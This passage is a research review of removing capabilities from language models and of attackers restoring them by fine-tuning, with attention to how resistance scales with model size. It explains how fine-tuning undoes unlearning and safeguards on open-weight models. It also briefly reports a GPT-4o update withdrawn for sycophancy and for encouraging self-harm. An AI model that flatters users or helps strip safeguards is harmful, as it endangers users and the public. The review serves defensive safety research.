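# Recovering removed AI capabilities by fine-tuning, and whether larger models resist it better

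## What it means to remove a capability, and who tries to bring it back

Capability removal is any method meant to leave a language model unable to do something, which is a stronger aim than training it to decline. Developers usually want this to prevent misuse. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with the knowledge behind biological weapons. A developer may therefore want a model that is good at biology in general but useless for biological weapons. The removed domain is the subject the developer wants gone, and the kept domains are everything the model should still do well (research papers mostly write "forget" and "retain"). In re-elicitation, somebody with a copy of the model trains it further on text from the removed domain until the capability comes back.

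### Weights, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are called weights, or parameters, and a copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

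Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69, and at a probability of 0.1 the loss would be about 2.3. A low loss on medical articles from outside the training data means that the model predicts medical prose well. Researchers often use this loss as a proxy for medical capability, partly because very small models do badly on medical exams regardless of what text they were trained on.

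Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model trains on a huge and varied body of text. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific body of text. The basic procedure of predicting and adjusting stays the same, so re-elicitation needs no special technique. A hospital that adapts a model to its radiology reports and an attacker who restores a removed subject use much the same procedure on different text.

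### Refusing, hiding and never having learned

A model may give no usable answer to questions about a dangerous virus because its developer trained it to refuse. Roland and colleagues loosely define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. By that definition, refusal training does not remove the capability. It restricts the output, as an external filter does, but the ability stays in the weights, and anyone who finds the right prompt or fine-tunes the refusals away can still use it.

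A model can also answer wrongly or in gibberish, rather than decline, while its weights retain most of what it learned in pretraining. The usual image for this state is a wrapper, and it comes from Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They found that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities a model already has. It typically adds a thin transformation on top, the wrapper, which makes the ability seem to have changed. Further fine-tuning on a task where the covered ability is useful revives it within a few gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights). The task need not look related to the ability, so a user can remove a safety wrapper by accident.

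In the remaining case, the model never learned the subject. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make this the standard for the whole field. They argue that genuine unlearning should produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for that and give the rest plainer names, such as refusal, suppression or obfuscation.

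The distinction matters because tests of a model's answers cannot separate the three states. A blanket refusal can drive a forgetting score to zero, whereas a model retrained without the data would still get some answers partly right, so a very bad score does not prove ignorance. Fine-tuning is a better test, because a little of it has often brought back material that researchers assumed was gone. Re-elicitation is therefore a way to check whether a capability was removed, as well as an attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks the states by the attacker each one stops. Suppression stops someone who can only send ordinary prompts. Only true forgetting would stop someone who has the weights, and the survey calls that an open challenge for large models.

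Even a model that was never taught a subject may know some of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that contained only scraps of French, which could still produce basic French with a suitable prompt. Similarly, a model trained without medical text has still learned English, some chemistry and how scientific arguments work, and an attacker starts from all of that. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning such a model on medical text teaches it medicine for the first time, though researchers use the same tests and similar terms for this as for restoring knowledge a model once had.

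### Three routes to removal

Post-hoc unlearning starts from a finished model that has learned the subject and changes its weights so that the capability no longer shows. The crudest version, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase its loss on text from the removed domain. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method researchers most often use for comparison, instead scrambles the model's internal activity on that text. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they avoid the cost of repeating the pretraining. However, they tend to hide the capability rather than remove it, and attackers have generally undone them within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer.

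Data filtering removes text about the target subject before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) screened documents with a list of keywords and, in one version, passed the flagged ones to a small classifier, using less than 1% of the computation that training took. Rathi and Radford filter single tokens, because a document about something else may contain a few relevant phrases. Both kinds of filter make mistakes, and the model can learn from the text they miss. Catching nearly all of the target text means throwing out good text too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the O'Brien classifier finds 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of what it flags belongs to the target. Filtering also gets expensive when a developer wants several versions of a model for different customers, because each version needs its own pretraining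 run.

The third route lets the model learn the subject, but in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Under gradient routing, text on the subject updates only designated weights (in some variants, mostly those), and the developer sets them to zero after training. A related approach trains adapters, small add-on sets of weights, on top of a model that never saw the subject. Roland and colleagues call the separable parts modules, and a modular model is one whose domain-specific parts can be switched off. A single training run then yields a version with the subject for trusted users and a version without it for everyone else.

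Developers can combine ways to remove a capability. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the data, then periodically apply gradient ascent to some of the removed documents during pretraining.

### The attacker

These methods have to withstand someone who has the model's weights, most often because the model is open-weight and anybody can download it. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so an ability that worries a closed developer this year may be in a downloadable model next year.

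The company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, filter its answers and withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it was sycophantic and sometimes encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Users can easily switch off any filter that ships with the weights, and people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

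Theft puts a closed model's weights in the same position, except when a developer has taken the modular route and serves both versions from one network. The domain-specific part is then still on the developer's servers, so a thief who takes the whole file gets the capability too and has nothing to restore.

The attack budget is the text, training steps and computation available to the attacker. Budgets vary widely between experiments. Roland and colleagues allow about half a million tokens per subject, roughly the length of a few long novels, and say that this models a limited adversary. O'Brien and colleagues used up to 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors and is still a modest budget. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the attack onerous. They add that thousands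 of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that if computation is that cheap, a real barrier would have to come from the text. An attacker who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands at little extra cost, but good text on a hazardous subject is scarce and takes expertise to assemble. Their own material came from WMDP, a public collection of fairly harmless text and test questions on topics bordering on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its makers reported spending over $200,000 on it. The argument is plausible but untested. O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how the effort put into a dataset affects the success of an attack that uses it, and a paper by Casper and colleagues, which shares several authors with theirs, calls it unclear whether text is a meaningful bottleneck.

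Some attacks involve no training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Removing a capability does little to stop an attacker who already has the right document and only wants help reading it.

### Harmless stand-ins

Almost none of the experiments remove anything dangerous. One reason is safety, which is also why O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the text they had filtered out. The other is model size, as Rathi and Radford say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Even their largest models did poorly on the relevant benchmarks when trained on ordinary web text, so they switched to a selection of educational text to get a usable signal. Researchers therefore remove a harmless subject and check what happens to the most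 closely related domain they kept.

| Study | Removed domain | Close kept domain | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Biology | 61 million to 1.8 billion |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Biology | 113 million to 1.03 billion |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish, in a model of English and Spanish children's stories | English | 8 to 64 million |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles in Wikipedia | Medicine, chemistry, environment | 254 million |
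| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | Other scientific papers and programming languages | 50 million to 5 billion |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to biological threats | General biology | 6.9 billion |

The stand-ins differ in how hard they are to separate from related knowledge. Spanish is easy to separate from English because its vocabulary is largely its own. Medicine overlaps with biology without a clear border, which is closer to the real problem. Lisp, a programming language that is rare compared with mainstream ones, represents niche or proprietary code.

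Several features of these experiments do not carry over to genuine hazards. Biology made up almost 4% of the Wikipedia tokens, which Shilov and colleagues think is probably more than the share of dangerous text in a real corpus. Medical articles are free and plentiful, so an experiment with them can't show how an attacker would fare when material is hard to find. Loss is also an indirect measure, because a model might predict papers better merely by learning how papers look. Roland and colleagues guarded against this by keeping ordinary scientific papers in the general training text. Even the test closest to weapons, the multiple-choice questions of O'Brien and colleagues, measures knowledge of facts rather than whether anyone could act on them.

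### Why "larger" also means "more data"

In most of these studies, larger models are also trained on more data. The researchers follow compute-optimal scaling, a 2022 rule from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The rule increases training data in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times the computation.

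Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, so the general training text grows from about 1 billion tokens to about 100 billion. They fixed the text on the four special subjects at 1% of that, so it grows from about 10 million tokens to about 1 billion. This raises the attacker's target, because researchers usually judge recovery against an unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size trained on all the data, and the largest baseline was trained on a hundred times as much text about the removed domain as the smallest. If resistance rises along such a series, the cause could be the extra parameters, the extra general text or the higher target, and researchers can't tell which from the series alone. O'Brien and colleagues are the exception, with about 80 tokens per parameter (550 billion tokens for 6.9 billion parameters), but they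 trained at only one size.

The models that prompt the worry are far larger than most of those in the table, and nobody is going to pretrain a frontier model several times just to attack it. Any conclusion about frontier models therefore depends heavily on the trend among the small ones, and in particular on whether a removed subject takes more effort to restore as models get larger.

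## How resistance is measured, and why the measure can decide the answer

Researchers have measured this effort in four main ways, and the trend with model size can go up on one and down on another.

In a fixed-budget test, every model is fine-tuned on the same amount of attack text, and the result is its remaining loss on the removed domain. Roland and colleagues use this test. The alternative is to fine-tune until the model's loss on the removed domain falls to that of the unfiltered baseline, and to count the tokens this takes. Glarou and Jaggi report these tokens to parity as a plain number, while Rathi and Radford plot them as a share of pretraining. Both papers also compare them with the tokens to parity for another removal method. Glarou and Jaggi use document filtering for this comparison, and Rathi and Radford use RMU.

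### Two invented models

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a small and a large model, both trained on filtered data, and a version of each that learned the subject and then went through unlearning.

| Invented figures | Small model | Large model | Which looks more resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | |
| Pretraining tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion | |
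| Unfiltered baseline's loss on the subject | 3.00 | 2.50 | |
| Loss after an attack with 50,000 tokens | 3.10 (0.10 above baseline) | 2.65 (0.15 above baseline) | Large |
| Tokens to parity | 200,000 | 160,000 | Small |
| Tokens to parity as a share of pretraining | 0.01% | 0.0008% | Small |
| Tokens to parity of the unlearned version | 100,000 | 40,000 | |
| Tokens to parity relative to the unlearned version | 2 times | 4 times | Large |

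These figures are consistent because the large model is further from its baseline after 50,000 tokens but then closes the gap faster. A budget of 160,000 tokens would reverse the fixed-budget result, because by then the large model has caught up with its baseline and the small one has not. Even after 50,000 tokens, the large model predicts the subject better than the small one (a loss of 2.65 against 3.10), and an attacker who just wants a useful model may not care how far it falls short of its baseline.

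The plain token count matters most when the attacker has limited text. If computation is the tighter limit, the large model is harder to attack, because it takes about ten times as much computation to process each token. Processing its 160,000 tokens therefore takes about eight times as much computation as processing the small model's 200,000.

The share of pretraining is the compute used in the fine-tuning attack divided by the compute used to pretrain the model. The number of parameters affects both equally and cancels, so the share is just fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens. Compute-optimal scaling increases pretraining tokens in proportion to model size, so the share falls as models grow unless tokens to parity grow as fast as the model does. In Rathi and Radford's chart, the share falls for every method they tried, which could happen whether larger models need more, less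 or the same amount of fine-tuning text. The differences in slope between methods are more informative.

A ratio to another method can rise just because the other method got worse. In the example, the ratio doubles even though the filtered model needs less text at the larger size.

### Converting loss into training compute

A gap in loss is hard to interpret on its own. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a gap of 0.1 can correspond to a little training or a lot. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into a compute ratio:

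CR = L⁻¹(loss of tested model) / L⁻¹(loss of baseline)

Here L is the baseline's learning curve, which gives its loss on the subject after any number of training steps. The inverse, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps at which the baseline had a particular loss. The curve is a power law fitted to about 100 tests of the baseline during training: L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. A compute ratio of 0.6 means the tested model predicts the subject as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training.

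Perfect removal would give a ratio of 0, but no competent model gets close, because predicting any text depends in large part on general language ability. In an experiment with children's stories, models still averaged 0.78 on story topics that had been filtered out of their training data.

Rathi and Radford use a related quantity, the compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training computation divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. They estimate the second figure by training unfiltered models of different sizes and plotting loss against training computation. For their largest token-filtered model, the slowdown on medical text is more than 7,000. Under compute-optimal scaling, that means a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with roughly 22 million. Shilov and colleagues apply the same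 idea to the kept domains, measuring the extra computation their variant of gradient routing needs to reach a given loss.

The slowdown is roughly the inverse of the compute ratio, but the two are not interchangeable, because one comes from a curve that plots a single model at unfinished stages and the other from a curve that plots a series of finished models.

Neither number measures resistance unless it is taken after someone has attacked the model. The 7,000-fold slowdown was measured before any attack, and a high starting loss can fall quickly. Rathi and Radford found that a model treated with RMU started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times the loss of the token-filtered model, but most of that gap disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps.

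Both conversions also have a property that affects trends. Suppose that the baseline's reducible loss R, the part that further training could still remove, follows a simple power law with exponent α. If the tested model's loss is higher by a gap g, then

CR = (R / (R + g))^(1/α)

If α = 0.3 and g = 0.1, a baseline with a reducible loss of 1.0 gives a ratio of (1.0/1.1)^3.33, or about 0.73. A larger and better-trained baseline with a reducible loss of 0.5 gives (0.5/0.6)^3.33, or about 0.54. The loss gap g is the same in both cases, but the ratio is a quarter lower for the second baseline and the slowdown rises from about 1.4 to 1.8.

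The example simplifies the published method. Roland and colleagues fit a curve with no floor, which means assuming that all of the loss is reducible, and this usually makes the effect milder. With an invented exponent of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 0.72 when the baseline's loss is 3.0 and about 0.68 when it is 2.5.

Lowering the loss by 0.1 does take more training when the loss is already low, so it would be unfair to call this an artefact. But the extra training goes into pretraining the baseline, and someone who fine-tunes a finished model doesn't have to repeat it. A compute ratio that falls with size is not enough to establish that the attack left a larger gap in loss, or that closing the gap would take more text.

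### What loss misses

Loss is an average over tokens, most of which have little to do with the removed subject. Roland and colleagues looked at single tokens in a few illustrative sentences and found that removal raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "viral" and "fission", and hardly at all on the rest. The average gap in loss can therefore be small even when the gap on specialised words is large.

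The opposite problem is more serious for tokens to parity, because average loss can recover while the knowledge does not. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a filtered model of 521 million parameters on medical research papers, and it matched the unfiltered baseline on such papers after about 120,000 tokens, or roughly three training steps. But its loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 above the baseline's before the attack and 1.54 above it at parity, so the model had not become better at answering them.

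The most likely explanation is that the model had adapted to the style of the papers, whereas the baseline was trained on educational web pages. Fine-tuning on papers probably also made the model worse at the question format, since its loss on general questions rose slightly (from 0.06 to 0.15 above the baseline). But this can't explain most of the medical gap, which existed before the attack. Adaptation to style is less of a problem for Roland and colleagues, who kept ordinary papers in the general training text.

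Question-answering tests get closer to what an attacker wants, and they come in three forms:

- **Multiple choice.** The model sees the options and picks a letter. Rathi and Radford first had to train their models on 122,000 practice questions, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. Even so, the test worked only at 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A score at chance can't distinguish slight ignorance from total ignorance, so it could also miss the early stages of recovery.
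- **Fill-in, or cloze.** The model sees only the question, and the researcher calculates its loss on each possible answer and counts the lowest as its choice. This needs no practice questions. Glarou and Jaggi skip the choice and report the loss on the correct answer, which can still change in small models whose accuracy is stuck near chance.
- **Free answers.** Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, asked them common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, grade the replies for relevance, coherence and correctness. This exposes fluent nonsense that the other formats would miss. One filtered model attributed botulism, a kind of food poisoning, to bullying and social media. The drawback is that the result depends on the grader and on the extra chat training.

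Rathi and Radford used these tests on unattacked models, but judged the attacks by loss on medical papers. Glarou and Jaggi also defined parity by loss on medical papers, though they tracked loss on medical answers during the attack as well. Most of what is known about resistance and model size therefore comes from measuring how well the models predict text.

### Attack settings and upper bounds

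A badly tuned attack makes any removal method look strong. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A rate that is too low makes the attack slow, and one that is too high can ruin the model. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, each search over learning rates for every model and keep the one that reaches parity fastest. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the next lower and next higher rates were slower or never reached parity.

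The measured resistance also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns each error into a change of the weights. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained most of their models with a recent optimiser called Muon, and an attacker who used the more common AdamW on them was slower. When they used AdamW for both pretraining and the attack, a filtered model of 113 million parameters took 270,000 tokens to reach parity, about twice the 130,000 it took with Muon for both, even though the choice of optimiser has nothing to do with removing medicine.

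Roland and colleagues set the attacker's learning rate by a fixed rule instead of searching for the best one. The rate is a quarter of the highest rate used in pretraining, which falls from 0.0013 at 50 million parameters to 0.00032 at 5 billion, so the attacker's rate also falls about fourfold. The rule is reasonable because larger models generally need lower rates. But if it suited the small models better, the large ones would look more resistant for that reason alone. The attack makes up to 200 passes over its text, which lowers this risk by giving a slow attack time to catch up.

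Those repeated passes make token counts hard to compare between studies. Roland and colleagues allow the attacker half a million tokens, but 200 passes over them amount to about 100 million tokens of training. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker read each token only once, for at most about 4 million tokens in the standard attack. An attacker with little text would reuse it, so a single-pass count may overstate how much text they need to collect.

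Earlier work on other safeguards shows how much the choice of test can matter. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method as the first to withstand rigorous attacks, based on the paper's own tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then used several case studies to caution against relying on such methods. Stronger fine-tuning settings substantially reduced the durability that earlier papers had reported. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of defences often find resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while outside testers find resistance to only several hundred.

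Even a well-tuned attack gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to recover a capability. If a model reaches parity after 100,000 tokens, better text, a better optimiser or a different technique might have achieved the same result with 20,000. Similarly, in a fixed-budget test, the best possible attack using the same text would leave no more loss than the attack tested, and might leave less. A developer deciding whether to release a model would want a lower bound on the attacker's effort, which no experiment of this kind can supply.

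Comparisons between methods are also uncertain, because each measured token count is only an upper bound on what the best attack would need, so the ratio of two counts could be too high or too low. A better attack that halved the tokens to parity for both filtering and RMU would leave their ratio unchanged, but one that worked only against filtering would shrink filtering's advantage. Trends with model size similarly depend on the attack being about equally close to the best possible one at every size. Researchers can search more settings to make that more plausible, but they can't confirm it.

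## Theory: why resistance should grow with model size, and why it might not

We can be more confident that a trend among small models will continue in larger ones if we can explain why it occurs. Several arguments suggest that a subject filtered out of the training data should get harder to restore as models grow, though each depends on assumptions that may be false. A serious argument for the opposite is that larger models learn more from any given text, including the text an attacker uses for fine-tuning.

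### General language first, the subject later

Much of what a small model learns from virology papers also helps it predict other text, such as common words, grammar and how scientific sentences usually continue. A small model trained without the papers learns nearly all of this elsewhere, so it predicts virology text almost as well. A larger model, trained for longer, has already learned these general patterns, so more of its further progress on virology text has to come from facts about viruses. A model trained without the papers has little access to those facts.

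Some invented figures show how this would widen the gap. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Suppose training lowers the loss on virology text to 3.5 for a small baseline model and 3.6 for a small filtered one, so nearly all of the improvement was general. Suppose also that a large baseline model reaches 2.5 and a large filtered one 2.8. The larger size then lowers the baseline's loss by 1.0 but the filtered model's by only 0.8. The difference of 0.2, a fifth of the baseline's extra improvement, came from virology text, and the gap between the two models has tripled from 0.1 to 0.3.

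Roland and colleagues suggest this explanation for why, before any attack, the compute ratio of filtered models on the removed domains fell as the models grew. They call it speculation. It fits their observation that removal raises the loss mainly on specialised words, but confirming it would require repeating that comparison at several model sizes to see whether those words account for the growing effect of removal.

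The explanation assumes that the kept text does not teach the subject, but a larger model also trains on more text about cell biology and chemistry, and it may infer more about viruses from that text. This is more likely for facts that follow from general principles than for arbitrary ones, such as the name of a strain.

It also assumes that a larger baseline is trained on more text about the subject. This was true by design for Roland and colleagues, but there may be only a fixed number of documents about a rare hazardous subject, in which case a larger baseline would gain less of an advantage.

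### A small attack on a growing target

Roland and colleagues also give a reason why the attack itself should fall further short as models grow. It uses half a million tokens of text, which is about a fifth of what the baseline was trained on for a subject at the smallest model size, but only about 0.2% at the largest.

The attack could therefore fall further short as models grow, even if nothing inside them became more resistant. The protection would still be real if good text on a dangerous subject is scarce, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, because an attacker limited to a fixed amount of text would end up further below what an unfiltered model could do. But an attacker who could collect text in proportion to model size would not face this problem.

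The argument also assumes that the share of the text matters, which is doubtful because a model learns more from the first thousand papers on a subject than from the next thousand. If the baseline's last hundred million tokens of virology added little, a small, well-chosen selection could recover most of the benefit. The scaling laws for fine-tuning described below give an estimate of how much an attacker loses by having less text.

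### Different scaling exponents

A third argument comes from Rathi and Radford's plot of loss on medical text against training compute, with both axes logarithmic. Loss fell less steeply for the filtered models than for the unfiltered ones. If both lines are straight, the compute slowdown has to grow as training compute increases.

To see why, let C be the computation used to train a model. The baseline's loss is aC^(−α) and the filtered model's loss is bC^(−β), where a and b are constants and β is smaller than α. An unfiltered model that matches the filtered one needs some smaller amount of computation, C′:

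a(C′)^(−α) = bC^(−β)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α)

and the slowdown is the ratio of the two amounts:

C / C′ = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is smaller than α, the exponent on C is positive, so the slowdown grows without limit as training scales up. If α and β were equal, the slowdown would be (b/a)^(1/α) at every size.

How much the slowdown grows depends heavily on how different the exponents are. Rathi and Radford's smallest and largest models differ by a factor of about 900 in training computation. With invented exponents of α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, the slowdown would rise 30-fold across that range. With β = 0.09, it would only double. The measured slowdown rose with model size to more than 7,000-fold at the largest, and differences between the exponents make such large numbers possible.

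The derivation ignores irreducible loss. No model can predict every word, because the writer could have chosen another, so loss approaches some floor E instead of zero. If E is the same for both kinds of model, the formula still works for the part of the loss above the floor. But a straight line drawn through the total loss will look too flat, because the apparent exponent is α(L − E)/L, which shrinks as L approaches E. This flattens the baseline's line more than the filtered one's, since the baseline is closer to the floor. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered line was flatter, so a shared floor can't explain their result.

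The floors may well differ, though. Some facts, such as the usual dose of a drug, may be impossible to learn from the kept text, however much of it a model trains on. The filtered models would then level off at a higher loss. Once they do, C′ stops growing, and the slowdown increases in direct proportion to C, faster than the formula predicts. Rathi and Radford calculate the slowdown from measured losses, so the choice of floor matters mainly when extending the lines to frontier models.

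This argument has better experimental support than the previous ones. But it concerns the cost of pretraining, and an attacker doesn't have to pretrain the model again.

### Teaching costs more than eliciting

How much information an attack has to supply may depend on whether the capability is hidden or absent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that elicits a capability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches one it lacks. A model may go from the same poor score to the same good one in both cases, but the amount of information it has to take in from the training data differs.

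Their measure treats loss as the length of a message. If a model gives probability p to the correct answer, someone with the same model can receive that answer in about −log₂ p bits, so more predictable answers take fewer bits to send. If Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model, Alice can send Bob the training answers one at a time, and both can train their copies in the same way after each answer. This training usually reduces the number of bits needed for later answers. The total number of bits is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trains on that example.

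Some of that cost remains even after training, because the final model still can't predict everything. Excess description length subtracts this remainder:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_final

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L_final is the final model's average loss on new examples. For text, each token can count as an example. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes on 100,000 tokens, and the average loss is 2.9 on those tokens before training on them and 2.7 on new text at the end. The EDL is 100,000 × 0.2 = 20,000 in the natural-logarithm units used for loss, or about 29,000 bits. Memorising examples doesn't add to the EDL. If the answers are random, for instance, training on them can't improve predictions of new ones, so the EDL is about zero.

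One of the paper's toy models shows why teaching needs more examples. It borrows the coupon collector's problem, in which somebody draws coupons at random until they have one of each kind. A task has a number of separate concepts, each example illustrates one of them at random, and the model has to see all of them before it can do the whole task. Completing a set of k concepts takes k(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) examples on average:

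| Concepts | Examples needed on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29 |
| 100 | 519 |
| 1,000 | 7,485 |

Early on, each example is surprising, but the model still fails on every concept the examples have not covered. The information it absorbs per example therefore rises as the examples come close to covering all the concepts, and falls once new examples only repeat concepts already covered. A model that already represents the concepts, and lacks only information about what the task requires, may need just one or two examples, and each further example adds less than the one before.

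Fine-tuning an unlearned model that still has knowledge of the subject in its weights is close to eliciting that knowledge, while fine-tuning a filtered model is closer to teaching it. If larger baseline models have learned more separate things about the subject, an attacker would have to teach a larger filtered model more to match its baseline, while unlocking a larger unlearned model would take about as little fine-tuning as unlocking a smaller one. Filtering's advantage over unlearning would then grow with model size.

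Donoway and colleagues preview a companion paper's experiments on models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned small sets of added weights and looked for the point at which this did clearly worse than fine-tuning the whole model. That point came at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight when the task only elicited an existing skill, and above 1 bit when it taught a new one, so the two kinds of task seem to differ in practice.

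Another experiment is less encouraging for developers who filter training data. When the researchers first taught models a related skill, multiplication written with an operator symbol, a later teaching task became an eliciting one, and the information threshold fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. A filtered model still has many related skills, and a larger model has more of them. If a model already knows cell biology and chemistry well, fine-tuning it on virology may be only partly a teaching task.

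EDL has limits as a measure of resistance. It depends on the training procedure, so a better attack changes it. It counts everything that improves prediction, including a new writing style, which models tend to pick up early and quickly. It also measures information in bits, not how many tokens of text the attacker needs. Even if a larger model needs more information to reach parity, it may extract more from each token, and so may not need more text.

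### Larger models learn more from the same text

Researchers at OpenAI measured this effect years before the current work on capability removal. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone. They then worked out how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would need to match the fine-tuned one, and called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

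D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For a million characters of Python, the formula gives about 250 million characters of transferred data for a model with 100 million parameters and about 600 million for one with 1 billion. Pretraining therefore contributes 2.4 times as much data to the larger model for the same fine-tuning text. According to Hernandez and colleagues, making the model 10 times larger has about the same effect as having 100 times more text to fine-tune on.

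They also tried pretraining on a mixture of half English and half code in other programming languages. The constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on D_F fell to 0.096, but the exponent on N stayed at 0.38. At 1 billion parameters and a million characters of Python, this makes the transferred data about 3.5 times as large. If other subjects behave like Python, keeping a closely related domain in the pretraining data means that restoring a removed one takes less fine-tuning data at every model size, but it doesn't change how quickly the benefit grows with size.

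Most of the transfer came from English, not from stray Python in the English text. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by adding Python amounting to 0.3% of the text, about as much as would explain what the models already knew. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the effective data should have doubled, but it rose 4.5-fold. The result also shows that a small amount of text missed by a data filter can contribute a lot.

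When Python training data was plentiful, the smallest models did worse if they had first been trained on English, and even 10 or 100 times as much Python as they could make good use of did not fix this. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect ossification. It is unlikely to help a developer much, because an attacker with little text is far from having that much data.

The formula does not directly predict tokens to parity, because it uses a comparison model trained only on Python. The attacker is trying to match a baseline that was trained on everything and also benefits from being larger.

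Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a law for the loss itself. They fine-tuned five models, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on between 300,000 and 30 million tokens from each of 12 kinds of text. Each run reused its text until the loss on unseen text from the same source stopped improving. The lowest loss followed

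L = E + A / (N^m · D^d)

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and E, A, m and d are constants for each kind of text. The exponents imply how much text a model needs to reach a given loss if it is 10 times larger:

| Fine-tuning text | m (model size) | d (amount of text) | Text needed at 10 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.06 | 0.19 | about 1/2 |
| GitHub code | 0.14 | 0.12 | about 1/15 |
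| Scientific preprints | 0.17 | 0.10 | about 1/50 |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.18 | 0.05 | about 1/4,000 |

The last figure is far outside the hundredfold range of text that Bethune and colleagues tested, so it is not a practical forecast. It is so extreme because extra medical papers improved the models very little, while extra size (with the longer pretraining that came with it) improved them a lot. No plausible amount of text would let a small model match one 10 times larger.

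The small values of d also weaken the argument from a shrinking share of text, because an attacker with far less text does only somewhat worse. Having a hundredth of the text raises the part of the loss above E by about 26% on medical papers and 58% on scientific preprints.

Larger models also help the attacker because fine-tuning them on one subject does less damage to their other abilities, which an attacker usually wants to keep. For medical papers, the part of this damage that varies with size falls to about a fifth when the model is 10 times larger. Mixing 1% of general pretraining text into the fine-tuning data prevented most of the damage anyway.

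None of these models had a subject filtered out of its pretraining data, so that data probably included some medical and scientific writing. A filtered model might gain less from its size.

### What general training cannot replace

There may be a limit to how far better general training can reduce the need for text on a subject. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, took a model with 2.8 billion parameters at 15 stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned each version on small samples of five kinds of data. The results fitted a law of this form:

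L = E + (P + G) · f^(−v)

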